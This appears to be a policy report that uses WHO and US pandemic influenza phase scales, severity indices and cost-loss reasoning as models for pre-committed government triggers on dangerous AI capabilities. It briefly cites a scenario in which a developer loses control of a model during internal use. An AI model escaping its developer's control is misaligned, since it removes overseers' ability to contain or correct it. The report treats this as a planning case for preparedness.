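# Pre-committed escalation triggers: pandemic influenza plans as a model for federal responses to AI capability thresholds

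## What a pre-committed trigger is and why governments use one

Governments plan for pandemic influenza by writing down, years ahead, which events will move them from watching a new virus to preparing for it and then to acting against it. For example, a government may start work on a vaccine after a cluster of human cases abroad, and close schools once there is sustained spread at home. A pre-committed trigger is a rule of this kind, with its measure and decision-maker fixed before the event. This report examines whether the US federal government could write such rules for artificial intelligence, deciding in advance what it will do when an AI model becomes able to help a novice make a biological weapon, or when criminals start using one to hack into hospitals and power companies.

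Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, recommended that the federal government write plans for specific AI emergencies, possibly with "red-lines" or "triggers" to determine when those plans take effect. AI companies already have written triggers in their safety frameworks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as resting on if-then commitments. For example, if a model can give novices meaningful help with weapons of mass destruction, the developer tightens security, restricts the model's use and monitors it in real time. Some of these commitments have worked as written. In April 2026 OpenAI rated its model GPT-5.5 "High" for cyberattack ability and added safeguards, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) treats as a case of a functioning threshold. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI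 Crisis Preparedness*, favor if-then commitments because they fix who acts, and how, without anyone having to predict when. They add that the first proponents of these commitments had governments in mind.

### The parts of a trigger

The Institute of Medicine's *Indicators and Triggers* (2013), a guide for US hospitals and emergency services, offers definitions that can be applied to AI with small changes. An indicator is something observable that people take as a sign of danger. A threshold is the value or event at which the indicator counts as met. Many thresholds have no consequence attached. A threshold becomes a trigger when someone ties it in advance to a decision or action.

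A usable trigger also needs a data source, a named decision-maker, a time limit and a rule for standing down. The examples below are invented, except for the influenza threshold, which follows a possible definition of "efficient" spread in *Updated Preparedness and Response Framework for Influenza Pandemics*, a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) planning document by Holloway, Rasmussen and colleagues.

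| Part | Influenza | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Spread of a new virus within households | Result of a test of how much a model helps novices with dangerous biology |
| Threshold | At least 20% of household members fall ill, in more than two communities | Novices with the model match trained biologists |
| Source of the data | State health departments | The developer, or government testers with access to the model |
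| Decision-maker | Secretary of Health and Human Services | Secretary of Commerce |
| Measure | Advise affected areas to close schools | Hold back the model's release |
| Time limit | 48 hours | 10 days |
| Standing down | Two weeks of falling cases | New safeguards pass a repeat test |

Planners tend to fill in the top rows and neglect the bottom ones. When COVID-19 reached Britain, the country had no rule for standing down its response and not much of a plan for starting one. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, Hallett faulted all four UK governments for not working out from the outset how to impose stringent restrictions and how to lift them.

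### Automatic triggers and triggers that force a decision

With an automatic trigger, the measure follows as soon as the threshold is met. The Institute of Medicine calls such triggers "scripted" and gives the example of an accident with more than 20 victims, where staff activate the mass-casualty plan without stopping to analyse the situation. A decision-forcing trigger requires named officials to examine the evidence and decide within a set time whether to act.

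The Institute's "non-scripted" trigger comes close to this. Experts first interpret uncertain data, then choose a response to fit. The Institute's example is the declaration of an influenza pandemic. The Institute asks planners to settle beforehand who is briefed, who does the analysis and who decides. But its definition contains no deadline, and without one a non-scripted trigger is hard to distinguish from ordinary discretion.

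The choice between the two kinds of trigger depends largely on the data. Clear local facts support automatic triggers, but the Institute expects state and national figures to need more interpretation because they hide large differences between places. By that reasoning, most federal triggers should force a decision rather than an automatic response. This applies even more to AI, because experts disagree about what the test results mean. Automatic responses can also commit too few resources or too many, because they are scripted in advance.

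### Why governments decide early

One argument for pre-committed triggers is that cases can multiply quickly during a delay. If cases double every T days, a delay of d days multiplies them by 2^(d/T). With a hypothetical doubling time of 3 days, a 12-day delay allows four doublings, so officials would face 1,600 cases instead of 100.

The doubling time in this illustration is realistic. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled every 3 days on average before governments intervened, with a range of 2.2 to 4.3 days between countries. At those rates, a 12-day delay multiplies cases by between 7 and 44. Most early publications had put the doubling time at 5 to 7 days, and an official who assumed 6 would have expected the same delay to multiply cases by only 4. Cases also keep growing after the decision to intervene.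 Pellis and colleagues found that distancing measures took at least 9 days to show an effect in the data, long enough for cases to rise another eightfold if they double every 3 days.

The number of deaths caused by delay is disputed. Hallett concluded that a lockdown one week earlier in March 2020 would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. A critic writing in UnHerd (2025) called that figure not credible and cited a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. Even the Inquiry's figure is smaller than simple doubling would suggest, since a week at that pace means fivefold growth, presumably because the milder restrictions of 16 March were already slowing the spread.

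A dangerous AI capability has no doubling time in this sense, but in the 12 days after a bad test result, the company could release the model or thieves could copy it. Either event would make useless some of the measures a government could have taken earlier.

A pre-committed trigger also counters the pressure on officials to wait for certainty. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2014) examines why aid agencies so rarely act on forecasts. In southern Somalia, 11 months of warnings preceded the famine of 2011. Donors had covered only 47% of the humanitarian appeal during several months of urgent warnings, but within two months of the famine declaration, funding exceeded the original request. The warnings were not tied to any specific action, funding or responsible person. Officials who act on a warning that comes to nothing are blamed for "acting in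 vain", so waiting is safer for their careers. The paper proposes a trigger in nearly the sense used here: a forecast threshold that automatically releases funds and gives a named body the mandate to act.

In AI the pressure is commercial as well. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the need to keep pace with rivals tends to defeat voluntary restraint. In one of Wasil and colleagues' scenarios, tests show that a model has dangerous abilities, but the company deploys it anyway because it fears that a less careful competitor will get there first. Governments that agree on a threshold beforehand still face such pressures, but they have the argument before anyone knows whose product or schools are at stake. Once the threshold is reached, an official who wants to do nothing has to explain why.

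### Why they keep some discretion

A plan may not fit the next event. Mengesha and colleagues point out that pandemic influenza topped the UK's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not anticipate a virus that spreads from people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did. Even an indicator as plain as a tornado strike can mislead. In 2011 one storm system produced a tornado that devastated Joplin, Missouri, and another that struck a Minneapolis neighbourhood. Joplin began its crisis response at once. In Minneapolis, according to the Institute of Medicine, no hospital or ambulance service activated its disaster plan, and rightly, because most injuries were minor.

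Acting early can also waste a measure. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, many schools closed after their first case. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* explains why this often did little more than delay the outbreak: nearly as many pupils could still catch the virus when they returned. Scientific American reported that in 1918, American cities that intervened within days of their first reported cases had about half the peak weekly death rate of cities that waited a week or more, and 20% fewer deaths overall. But *Optimal timing* cites evidence that some cities did better by intervening later. A trigger should therefore guard against acting too early as well as too late.

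Pre-commitment can also shift a dispute from what to do to whether the threshold has been reached. Holloway and colleagues accept that no one can define detailed indicators for every situation, and they offer their framework as a non-binding guide. They are just as clear that some decisions cannot wait, such as the decision to make a pandemic vaccine, which takes so long that officials usually have to commit well before the data can justify it with certainty.

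### How certain is certain enough

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes a simple rule from weather forecasting for acting on uncertain warnings. Someone who can pay a cost C to protect against an event that would otherwise cause a loss L does best, over many occasions, by acting whenever the probability of the event exceeds C/L. Richardson cites a ratio of 0.125 for gritting winter roads, so a council should send out the lorries whenever the chance of ice is above one in eight.

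Richardson's rule assumes complete protection, which no measure against a pandemic provides. A small extension deals with this. Let p be the probability that the threat is real and e the share of the loss that the measure prevents. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pL. Acting costs C and leaves an expected loss of p(1 − e)L. Acting is therefore worthwhile when

p > C/(eL).

Suppose, again as an illustration, that a threat would do 100 billion dollars of harm if it proved real.

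| Measure | Cost C (billion dollars) | Share of loss prevented, e | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra laboratory testing | 0.1 | 10% | 1% |
| Early vaccine order | 2 | 40% | 5% |
| Short school closure | 20 | 40% | 50% |
| Long school closure | 50 | 40% | 125% (never) |

A single probability threshold for the whole response makes little sense. If a government waited for 50% confidence before doing anything, it would give up the testing and the vaccine order, both of which were good bets long before that point. If it closed schools at 5%, it would spend 20 billion dollars to save an expected 2 billion. A scale of tiers, with cheap measures at the bottom and costly ones at the top, makes more sense. The cheap measures are also the best suited to automatic triggers, because a mistake costs little. For AI, the bottom tier might be a demand for a company's test results, and the top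 tier a block on a model's release.

Nobody knows L for an AI catastrophe, and estimates of p vary enormously. The formula is still somewhat useful because L is the same in every row, so a tenfold error in L moves all the thresholds together without changing their order. The formula also shows how delay affects the required probability. Waiting usually improves the estimate of p, but it can lower e. If delay halves what a short school closure can prevent, from 40% to 20%, the required probability rises from 50% to 100%, so only certainty would justify the closure. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020) extends the cost-loss model to this choice between acting and waiting.

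Any threshold short of certainty will sometimes be wrong. A false alarm occurs when the threshold is met but the threat does not arrive, as in 1995, when the Netherlands evacuated some 200,000 people and the dykes held. A missed alarm occurs when the threat arrives but the threshold was never met. Lowering a threshold reduces missed alarms but increases false ones, and for cheap measures the right number of false alarms can be very high. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) illustrates this with a warning that costs six villagers an hour's work at 10 dollars each and a wolf that threatens three sheep worth 200 dollars each. The ratio of the cost of responding to the potential loss is 0.1, so the boy should shout when the chance of a wolf is at least 10%, even though up to 90% of his warnings could then be false.

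The villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms. When Roulston and Smith let compliance fall as false alarms rise, the best threshold goes up, reaching about 58% in their simplest version for a measure that costs very little. That version is highly simplified and assumes the link between false alarms and compliance. It does suggest treating measures that need public cooperation differently from those that don't, such as extra laboratory testing, which can keep its 1% threshold.

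### From first case to pandemic, from training to release

Triggers are tied to points in a sequence of events, which differs by threat. For pandemic influenza, the sequence starts with influenza A viruses that circulate in birds and pigs. Occasionally one infects a person, and usually it spreads no further. Holloway and colleagues describe a pig virus that caused about 300 human cases in the United States, linked to agricultural fairs in the summers of 2011 to 2013, and then faded. A virus becomes pandemic when it keeps passing efficiently from person to person. Cases then rise, peak and fall, often in several waves, until after some years the virus behaves like seasonal influenza. The World Health Organization's (WHO) official phases follow this course. How far a virus spreads is separate from its severity, the harm that each case does. The H7N9 bird virus found in China in 2013 killed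 a large share of its known patients without spreading widely, while the 2009 virus spread worldwide and was comparatively mild.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A developer trains it by running vast amounts of data through a large computing cluster, then carries out capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, often with its safeguards switched off. Staff may use the model for AI research and other work before customers get it. The developer can release the model through its own servers, where it can later withdraw access, or publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, which nobody can recall.

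The order is not strict, and testing can start during training. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, where companies promised to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". The earlier assessments matter because harm can occur before release. In the scenario from Wasil and colleagues, the developer loses control of a model while using it internally, so a trigger tied to release would never be met. A public laboratory can find a new virus in a patient's swab, but an unreleased model normally exists only on machines that its developer controls, so a government that wants an indicator at that stage has to get it from the company.

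## The World Health Organization's six-phase influenza scale of 2009

In April 2009 WHO published its third influenza pandemic scale in ten years. The scale had six phases, running from viruses that infect only animals to outbreaks among people in several parts of the world. Governments had to use it almost at once because a new H1N1 virus appeared that same month. WHO replaced it with four looser phases in 2013.

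### Two earlier scales

WHO designed its first pandemic scale partly to cope with false alarms. In 1976 an influenza virus resembling one found in American pigs killed a military recruit. The US government began a mass vaccination campaign, but the virus never spread beyond the training camp. In 1997 the bird virus H5N1 infected people in Hong Kong, and the human cases stopped when officials destroyed the chickens in markets and farms. WHO's *Influenza Pandemic Plan* (1999) created three "Preparedness Levels" below a pandemic, so that WHO could report a worrying virus and start precautions without causing panic. Level 1 required one human case of a new subtype, meaning a class of influenza A virus that had not recently circulated in people. Level 2 required at least two confirmed infections. Level 3 required clear person-to-person spread in the general population, with at least one outbreak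 lasting two weeks. To declare a pandemic, WHO needed several outbreaks in one country, spread to other countries, and signs that serious illness and death were likely in at least part of the population.

By 2005, H5N1 had persisted in Asian poultry for two years and was killing people who caught it. Health agencies had also stopped SARS, a new respiratory disease, in 2003, which suggested that fast action might contain a new influenza virus near its source. In its *Global influenza preparedness plan*, WHO (2005) therefore paid more attention to the early stages. Phase 3 now meant human infections with at most rare spread to a close contact. Phase 4 meant small clusters with limited spread between people, for example fewer than 25 cases lasting less than two weeks. Phase 5 meant larger but still local clusters, for example 25 to 50 cases over two to four weeks.

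These cluster sizes were a proxy for the basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people each patient infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out if R₀ is below 1 and can keep growing if it is above 1. Nobody can calculate R₀ in the first days of a cluster, but WHO's modelling suggested a value of 0.5 or less for the smaller cluster and between 0.5 and 1 for the larger. The sizes were only examples. The formal choice between Phases 3, 4 and 5 depended on WHO's assessment of pandemic risk, which could include the rate of transmission, the severity of illness, the virus's genes and "other scientific parameters".

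H5N1 showed how unclear the threshold for Phase 4 was. In rare cases the virus passed from a patient to a relative caring for them, which closely resembles limited spread in a small cluster, yet WHO did not move to Phase 4. Neira's *Pandemic H1N1 2010*, a set of slides from WHO's influenza programme, lists "Why aren't we in phase 4 for H5N1?" among the questions that the 2005 phases had raised, along with when to start containment and whether the phases portrayed the risk accurately.

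WHO began rewriting the phases in 2007. Its *Pandemic influenza preparedness and response* (2009) kept six phases, to avoid disrupting national plans, but based the definitions on "observable phenomena". Officials now had to establish whether a virus was causing outbreaks in communities, and in which countries, rather than judge how well it had adapted to humans.

The 2009 scale kept the old phase numbers, but its Phase 4 seems to have set a higher bar than the old Phase 5. In WHO's modelling, the example clusters for the old Phases 4 and 5 both implied a virus with R₀ no higher than 1. The new Phase 4 required a virus that could sustain outbreaks, which implies R₀ above 1. If a national plan had tied a measure to "Phase 4" in 2006, that measure would have started later under the new scale, even though no one had edited the plan.

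### The phases and their measures

WHO specified the events and actions below. The evidence column is an inference from its definitions.

| Phase | Defining event | Evidence needed | Main actions in affected countries | Main actions in countries not yet affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No reports of circulating animal influenza viruses infecting people | Surveillance of animals and people | Write, rehearse and update pandemic plans | Same |
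| 2 | An animal virus has infected people | Laboratory confirmation of a human infection | Same as Phase 1 | Same as Phase 1 |
| 3 | Sporadic cases or small clusters, but not enough human-to-human spread to sustain community-level outbreaks | Laboratory results, and interviews tracing patients to animals or close contacts | Same as Phase 1 | Same as Phase 1 |
| 4 | Verified human-to-human spread able to sustain community-level outbreaks | Field investigation linking patients to each other rather than to a shared animal source | Rapid containment | Readiness for a pandemic response |
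| 5 | Sustained community-level outbreaks of the same virus in at least two countries in one WHO region | Matching viruses, and local spread in both countries | Pandemic response under national plans | Readiness for an imminent response |
| 6 | Phase 5, plus sustained community-level outbreaks in at least one country in another region | The same evidence from a third country | Same as Phase 5 | Same as Phase 5 |
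| Post-peak period | Influenza has fallen below its peak in most countries with adequate surveillance | Falling case counts | Evaluate, recover, prepare for a second wave | None listed |
| Possible new wave | Influenza is rising again in most of those countries | Rising case counts | Respond | None listed |
| Post-pandemic period | Influenza is back at seasonal levels in most of those countries | Counts typical of seasonal influenza | Evaluate, revise plans, recover | None listed |

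The six phases lead to only three sets of measures: planning in Phases 1 to 3, containment in Phase 4, and a pandemic response in Phases 5 and 6. In *Strengthening response to pandemics and other public-health emergencies* (2011), an independent committee that reviewed WHO's performance found the structure "needlessly complex", with more stages than distinct responses. The committee thought it was more useful for planning than for running an operation.

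The clearest case is the move from Phase 5 to Phase 6, when WHO's main advice did not change for countries with or without outbreaks. Phase 6 therefore triggered no new measure unless a government had set one in its own plan. The phase also applied worldwide once WHO announced it, although the virus would reach countries at different times. WHO suggested that governments add their own distinctions, such as whether the virus was already within their borders or in a neighbouring country.

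### The steps to Phases 4, 5 and 6

The scale moves from preparation to response at Phase 4, which requires verified transmission between people that can sustain an outbreak in a community. More limited spread does not meet this threshold. If a patient infects an unprotected carer, for example, the world stays at Phase 3, because infection through such close contact shows little about whether the virus can spread through a town. At Phase 4, the affected country would try to contain the virus or delay its spread by using antiviral drugs from WHO's stockpile and limiting non-essential movement in and out of the containment area.

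It can be hard to tell early in an outbreak whether a virus has this ability. Suppose ten people catch a virus from poultry and it then passes through five rounds of infection. The expected total is 47 cases if R₀ is 0.9 and the outbreak is fading, or 77 if R₀ is 1.1 and it is growing. Luck or a few missed patients could easily hide that difference. A typical pandemic virus would be easier to recognize. WHO put the reproduction number of the 1957 virus at 1.5, which gives 208 cases in the same example.

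Phase 5 requires sustained community-level outbreaks in two countries within one of WHO's six regions. WHO described Phase 5 as a strong signal that a pandemic was imminent and that little time remained to finish preparing. Phase 6, the pandemic phase, also requires such an outbreak in a third country, in a different region.

Countries are easy to count, but the regions are administrative and don't always match how a virus spreads. Indonesia and Malaysia share a land border on Borneo but were in different regions in 2009, so sustained outbreaks in those two countries alone would not have met the definition of Phase 5. Read literally, the definition would also have excluded outbreaks in six countries, one in each region, although any sensible official would have called that a pandemic.

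### Who declares a phase, and on what evidence

WHO's Director-General decided whether to change the phase, after consulting other organisations and the affected countries. The guidance set no deadline for the decision. A phase change was therefore closer to the Institute of Medicine's non-scripted trigger than to an automatic one. The rules for standing down were also less detailed than those of 2005, when WHO promised to set a review date with every new phase and listed criteria for moving back down. The 2009 section on phase changes made no provision for review dates, though it allowed a return from Phase 4 to Phase 3 if containment worked.

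The evidence starts with a swab from a patient. As WHO described the system in 1999, national influenza laboratories grow the virus and test it against a standard kit of reagents. A virus that is hard to type may be new, so the laboratory sends a sample to a WHO Collaborating Centre. WHO had four such centres for human influenza at the time, in Atlanta, London, Melbourne and Tokyo, equipped to handle dangerous strains safely.

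Governments then have a legal duty to notify WHO under the International Health Regulations (2005), a treaty-like instrument that came into force in 2007 and bound 194 states. They must report every human case of influenza caused by a new subtype within 24 hours of assessing it, and WHO's *IHR Brief 2* confirms that a single case is enough. The amendments that countries agreed in 2024 kept this duty, according to the UK Government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*.

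Other events go through a test with four criteria, and a government must notify WHO if at least two apply:

- The impact on public health is serious.
- The event is unusual or unexpected.
- There is a significant risk of international spread.
- There is a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade.

This test applies even when nobody has identified the virus yet. If a dozen healthy young adults in one city developed severe pneumonia, the event would be serious and unusual, and the government would have to report it without waiting for laboratory results. WHO can also collect unofficial reports, including from the press, and ask a government to verify them within a set time.

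The 24-hour deadline runs from the government's assessment, so a country that is slow to test patients can report late without breaking the rule. Many countries also lacked the capacity to meet their obligations. The review committee cited a survey to which 128 of the 194 states responded. Only 58% of those states had plans to build the required capacities, and as few as 10% said they had fully established them. In some countries, the office responsible for contacting WHO lacked the authority to do so promptly. The committee considered the lack of enforceable sanctions the most important structural weakness of the Regulations.

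### What the phases did not cover

WHO said that the phases were a planning tool, not a forecast. They tracked pandemic risk only loosely, and in Phases 1 to 3 the risk was unknown. They might also occur out of order. If a virus with mild, nonspecific symptoms spread widely before anyone noticed it, the world could go straight from Phase 3 to Phase 5 or 6. WHO weakened this disclaimer somewhat by printing estimated probabilities next to the phases, with "medium to high" for Phase 4 and "high to certain" for Phase 5, which a minister could naturally have read as a forecast.

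WHO planned to rate severity on a separate scale of mild, intermediate and severe, based on the share of patients who died, unusually severe illness, unexpected patterns of death and unusual complications. By 2009 it had gradually removed severity from the phase definitions. In 1999 WHO could declare a pandemic only if serious illness and death were likely, and in 2005 severity was still one factor it might consider in choosing a phase.

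There is a good case for this separation because early data on severity are scarce, and a phase change that had to wait for them might come too late. But governments then need a second assessment before they can choose their measures. In the cost-loss rule, a phase roughly indicates the probability p but gives almost no information about the loss L. WHO intended the severity rating to help governments decide whether disruptive measures were worthwhile, but warned them against linking a global rating directly to national action.

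This gap may have seemed tolerable because planners assumed that a pandemic would kill many people. According to the review committee, a decade of planning had centred largely on H5N1, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections.

WHO also let its two most urgent measures go ahead without a phase change. A country could begin containment before or after Phase 4, and its own government made the final decision. Because vaccine production takes so long, WHO would not wait for a declaration to start deciding whether manufacturers should switch from seasonal to pandemic vaccine.

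These measures required different amounts of evidence. WHO would speed up work on vaccine viruses once it had "credible evidence" suggesting that a virus could sustain human-to-human transmission. Preliminary steps towards containment could begin when the information was "highly suggestive, but not yet definitive". A full containment operation required "compelling" evidence, and Phase 4 required verification. These requirements work like a ladder, although WHO did not present them as one. They fit the cost-loss rule quite well, since preparing a vaccine virus costs much less than sealing off a district.

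### One virus from Phase 3 to Phase 6

In a hypothetical outbreak, a bird virus infects people for the first time. The world is already at Phase 3 because other animal viruses occasionally cause human cases. On day 1 a poultry farmer goes to hospital with pneumonia. The national laboratory cannot type the virus, and on day 9 a Collaborating Centre identifies it as a new subtype. The health ministry assesses the result that day, so it must notify WHO by day 10. By day 16 the farmer's wife and an unprotected nurse are also ill, but the world remains at Phase 3.

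By day 30 a nearby town has had 40 cases over three weeks, many of them in people who do not keep poultry. On the 1999 scale this would probably be Level 3, since the outbreak has lasted more than two weeks. On the 2005 scale it matches the example for Phase 5. On the 2009 scale it could be Phase 3 or Phase 4, depending on how officials read three terms that WHO left without numbers:

- **"Verified".** Many of the patients shop at the same live-bird market. Investigators have to decide whether the market could explain the cluster.
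- **"Community-level".** Thirty of the 40 patients belong to one boarding school. Some officials would count the school as a community, and others would wait for cases across the town.
- **"Sustained".** New cases rose for two weeks and then levelled off. The virus may be dying out, or the school may have run out of pupils to infect.

WHO could already be preparing a vaccine virus, and the country could be planning containment. On day 38 a second town reports an outbreak. Investigators trace a chain of four patients who had no contact with birds, and the Director-General declares Phase 4.

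On day 50, a neighbouring country in the same region reports 25 cases, of whom 19 are returning travellers and six are members of their households. These are imported cases with limited spread, so the phase does not change. Two weeks later that country has 200 cases with no link to travel, and the Director-General declares Phase 5.

On day 70, a country in another region has 300 cases, nearly all in schools, and health workers can trace almost every one to a traveller or a known patient. If the Director-General counts school outbreaks as community-level, Phase 6 begins that day. If the standard is patients with no traceable source, Phase 6 might begin on day 85, when the country would have about 2,400 cases if they double every five days. Good contact tracing would prolong the delay, because the outbreak appears to fall short of community spread for as long as health workers can link its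 cases. A country that tested hardly anyone would have no confirmed outbreak to report, so its cases would not count towards Phase 6.

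## United States influenza plans of 2006 to 2008: when to act and how strongly

A WHO phase applied to the whole world, so an American governor could not tell from it whether the virus had reached their state or how deadly it was. Between 2006 and 2008, the US federal government wrote its own plans to address both questions. It began with a seven-stage scale, added a severity index a year later, and then defined smaller intervals with separate triggers for the states and the nation.

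### The federal stages

The White House published a pandemic strategy in November 2005 and, in May 2006, a plan for carrying it out. A chapter of that plan, *Federal Government Response to a Pandemic* (2006), sets out stages that follow a virus as it approaches and then enters the United States. The table lists these stages with the matching WHO phases, on the 2005 scale, and some of the actions in *Federal Response Stages*, a summary from the government's pandemic website.

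| Stage | Defining event | WHO phase | Examples of federal actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | New outbreak in domestic animals in an at-risk country | 1 to 3 | Prepare to send a rapid response team |
| 1 | Suspected human outbreak overseas | 3 | Send the team, prepare to screen travelers |
| 2 | Confirmed human outbreak overseas | 4 or 5 | Screen travelers, activate quarantine stations |
| 3 | Widespread human outbreaks overseas | 6 | Deploy drug stockpiles, switch vaccine production to the new virus |
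| 4 | First human case in North America | 6 | Limit non-essential domestic travel, treat patients with antiviral drugs |
| 5 | Spread throughout the United States | 6 | Advise on community measures, keep essential services running |
| 6 | Recovery and preparation for further waves | 6 | Recover and prepare |

The planners separated "immediate actions", agreed on beforehand and triggered by each new stage, from "policy decisions", which officials would make at the time. At Stage 2, for example, activating the quarantine stations was an immediate action, but switching vaccine factories from seasonal vaccine to a vaccine against the new virus was a policy decision. By Stage 3, the switch was also an immediate action. This resembles the distinction between automatic and decision-forcing triggers, except that the planners set no deadline for the decisions.

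The plan also set one unusually exact threshold. The government would begin its pandemic response at Phase 4, which the planners defined as two documented generations of human-to-human transmission anywhere in the world. That means one patient infects a second, who infects a third. Because the plan spelled out this definition, the threshold would keep its meaning even if WHO redefined the phase, as it did in 2009.

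CDC soon found the stages inadequate. Its *Interim Guidance on Use of Intervals, Triggers, and Actions for Novel Influenza* (2009) lists four faults. The first is that the stages were too broad. A city would take many of its measures to slow an epidemic between the first North American case in Stage 4 and nationwide spread in Stage 5. The stages were also designed for a pandemic that started abroad. If the first cases had appeared in Texas, the government would have jumped straight to Stage 4 and lost the preparation time that the earlier stages were meant to provide. CDC considered a domestic start possible because people travel so much, many countries have limited surveillance, and American animals carry influenza viruses too.

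Organizations also disagreed about when each stage began and ended. "Spread throughout United States" could mean cases in ten states or in fifty. Finally, the stages applied to the whole country at once, even though New York might have thousands of cases while Montana was still trying to contain its first.

The 2006 plans gave the least guidance on the most disruptive measures. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote in its own pandemic plan that it lacked both the science and the experience to set firm guidelines for measures such as closing schools and stopping public transportation. Federal, state and local agencies would have to work out the trigger points with universities.

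### A severity index modeled on hurricanes

State and local health agencies asked for more specific advice, and CDC responded in February 2007 with its *Interim Pre-pandemic Planning Guidance*. The guidance introduced the Pandemic Severity Index, which sorts pandemics into five categories. *HHS ties pandemic mitigation advice to severity* (CIDRAP News, 2007) quotes CDC's director, Julie Gerberding, as saying that the planners had copied the hurricane scale, which Americans knew well after Hurricane Katrina.

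The index relies mainly on the case fatality ratio, the share of people who fall ill that die. To show what each category would mean, CDC assumed that 30% of Americans would fall ill and that nobody would take any measures. Then

deaths = population × illness rate × case fatality ratio.

If 90 million people fall ill in a population of about 300 million, a case fatality ratio of 0.1% gives 90,000 deaths and a ratio of 2% gives 1.8 million. These figures match the CDC estimates in Patient Care Online's *CDC rates flu pandemics killing power category five worst*, and the same multiplication gives the values in between.

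| Category | Case fatality ratio | Deaths without measures | Household quarantine and adult distancing | School dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.1% | Below 90,000 | Generally not recommended | None |
| 2 | 0.1% to 0.5% | 90,000 to 450,000 | If local officials see a need | Up to 4 weeks, if local officials see a need |
| 3 | 0.5% to 1% | 450,000 to 900,000 | If local officials see a need | Up to 4 weeks, if local officials see a need |
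| 4 | 1% to 2% | 900,000 to 1.8 million | Recommended | Up to 12 weeks |
| 5 | 2% or more | 1.8 million or more | Recommended | Up to 12 weeks |

CDC officials put the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 in Category 2 and that of 1918 in Category 5.

The fatality ratio is a reasonable choice for an index that has to use a single number. The illness rate could not rise much more than threefold from the assumed 30%, while the categories span more than a twentyfold range in fatality. CDC also expected to be able to estimate the ratio early, from the first clusters, when it would know little about the illness rate or how quickly the virus spread.

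Early estimates can still be badly wrong. Suppose 2 of the first 100 known patients die. The estimated fatality ratio is 2%, which is Category 5. But with so few deaths, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, which covers every category except the first. And if another 900 people had been ill at home without seeing a doctor, the ratio would be 0.2%, or Category 2. CDC acknowledged that data might be limited at first and suggested that officials could err on the side of caution, then adjust.

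### What each category called for

In every category, CDC recommended that ill people stay at home for about 7 to 10 days. The stronger measures applied to people who might not be ill. Under household quarantine, everyone living with a patient would stay at home for 7 days, and the 7 days would restart if another member fell ill. Adult distancing included telework, staggered shifts and canceling large gatherings. School dismissal also covered colleges and childcare, and parents would have to keep children apart outside school because they might otherwise infect each other elsewhere.

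CDC focused on schools because children are more susceptible to influenza than adults and usually shed more virus for longer. It cited a nationwide school closure in Israel during an influenza epidemic, when diagnoses of respiratory infections fell by 42%. To support the whole package of measures, CDC relied on mathematical models and preliminary studies of American cities in 1918. It acknowledged that nobody had validated the models with real data, and it described the benefit of combining several partly effective measures as an unproven hypothesis.

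The harms of closing schools were easier to foresee. The online edition of the guidance, *Community Strategy for Pandemic Influenza Mitigation*, uses a Harvard poll to estimate that in about one in seven households with schoolchildren, no adult could keep working during a three-month closure. About 2 million children would have a major problem without free school meals. A closure on this scale is much easier to justify at a fatality ratio of 1.5%, which implies 1.35 million deaths, than at 0.05%, which implies 45,000.

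Like the WHO phases, the five categories led to only three sets of measures. The measures also became much stronger at a case fatality ratio of 1%. At 0.9%, local officials could decide whether to dismiss schools for up to four weeks, but at 1.1% CDC recommended planning to dismiss them for up to twelve. Early data were rarely precise enough to distinguish those two ratios.

The 12 weeks came from a rough calculation. CDC expected a pandemic wave to last six to eight weeks in a community, and expected successful measures to lower its peak but prolong it. In many American cities in 1918, deaths rose again after officials relaxed their measures while the virus was still circulating. CDC had no rule for deciding when to stop. The online edition lists both the trigger points for starting measures and the signs that would justify lifting them as subjects for further research.

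### Why deaths did not set the timing

CDC used deaths to choose the measures but advised that mortality estimates alone were "not suitable trigger points for action". A fatality ratio doesn't show where a virus is spreading. If doctors in Jakarta found that a virus killed 1.5% of patients, the finding would matter to Ohio, but it would not be a reason to close schools there while the virus was still in Indonesia. Closing them that early would cause hardship without any benefit, and CDC worried that people would tire of the measures before they needed them.

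Waiting for local deaths, by contrast, would mean acting late. Suppose that 1% of people who fall ill die, and that they do so 12 days after falling ill. On average, one of the first 100 people to fall ill would die. CDC expected unchecked cases to double about every three days, so by the time of that death there would be about 1,600 cases. If the fatality ratio were 0.1%, there would be about 16,000.

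The models in the guidance suggested that measures lose their effect rapidly once more than 1% of an area's population has fallen ill, which is 10,000 cases in a city of a million people. An outbreak that starts with a cluster of ten cases and doubles every three days reaches that number in about 30 days. Officials who acted on the cluster would have most of a month before then. Waiting for the first death would leave them about eight days with the deadlier virus and would already be too late with the milder one.

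CDC therefore chose the arrival and spread of the virus as its main trigger, and used the same trigger for all five categories. The threshold was a laboratory-confirmed cluster of cases in a state or neighboring region, with evidence of community transmission (linked cases in more than one household). State health authorities would then activate the measures for the category in force.

This was much more exact than WHO's "community-level outbreaks". A sick family would not meet the threshold unless they had also infected someone outside the household, such as a neighbor. CDC was less exact about the word "region". It had in mind metropolitan areas that cross state lines, so New York might reasonably act on a cluster in the New Jersey suburbs. It also noted that New York City may have closer links to London and Hong Kong than to nearby rural areas, which a trigger based on distance does not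 account for.

Many people would have preferred to act sooner. The guidance describes public meetings where nearly half of the participants wanted measures to start when the virus first reached the United States, and about a third wanted them to start when it first reached their own state.

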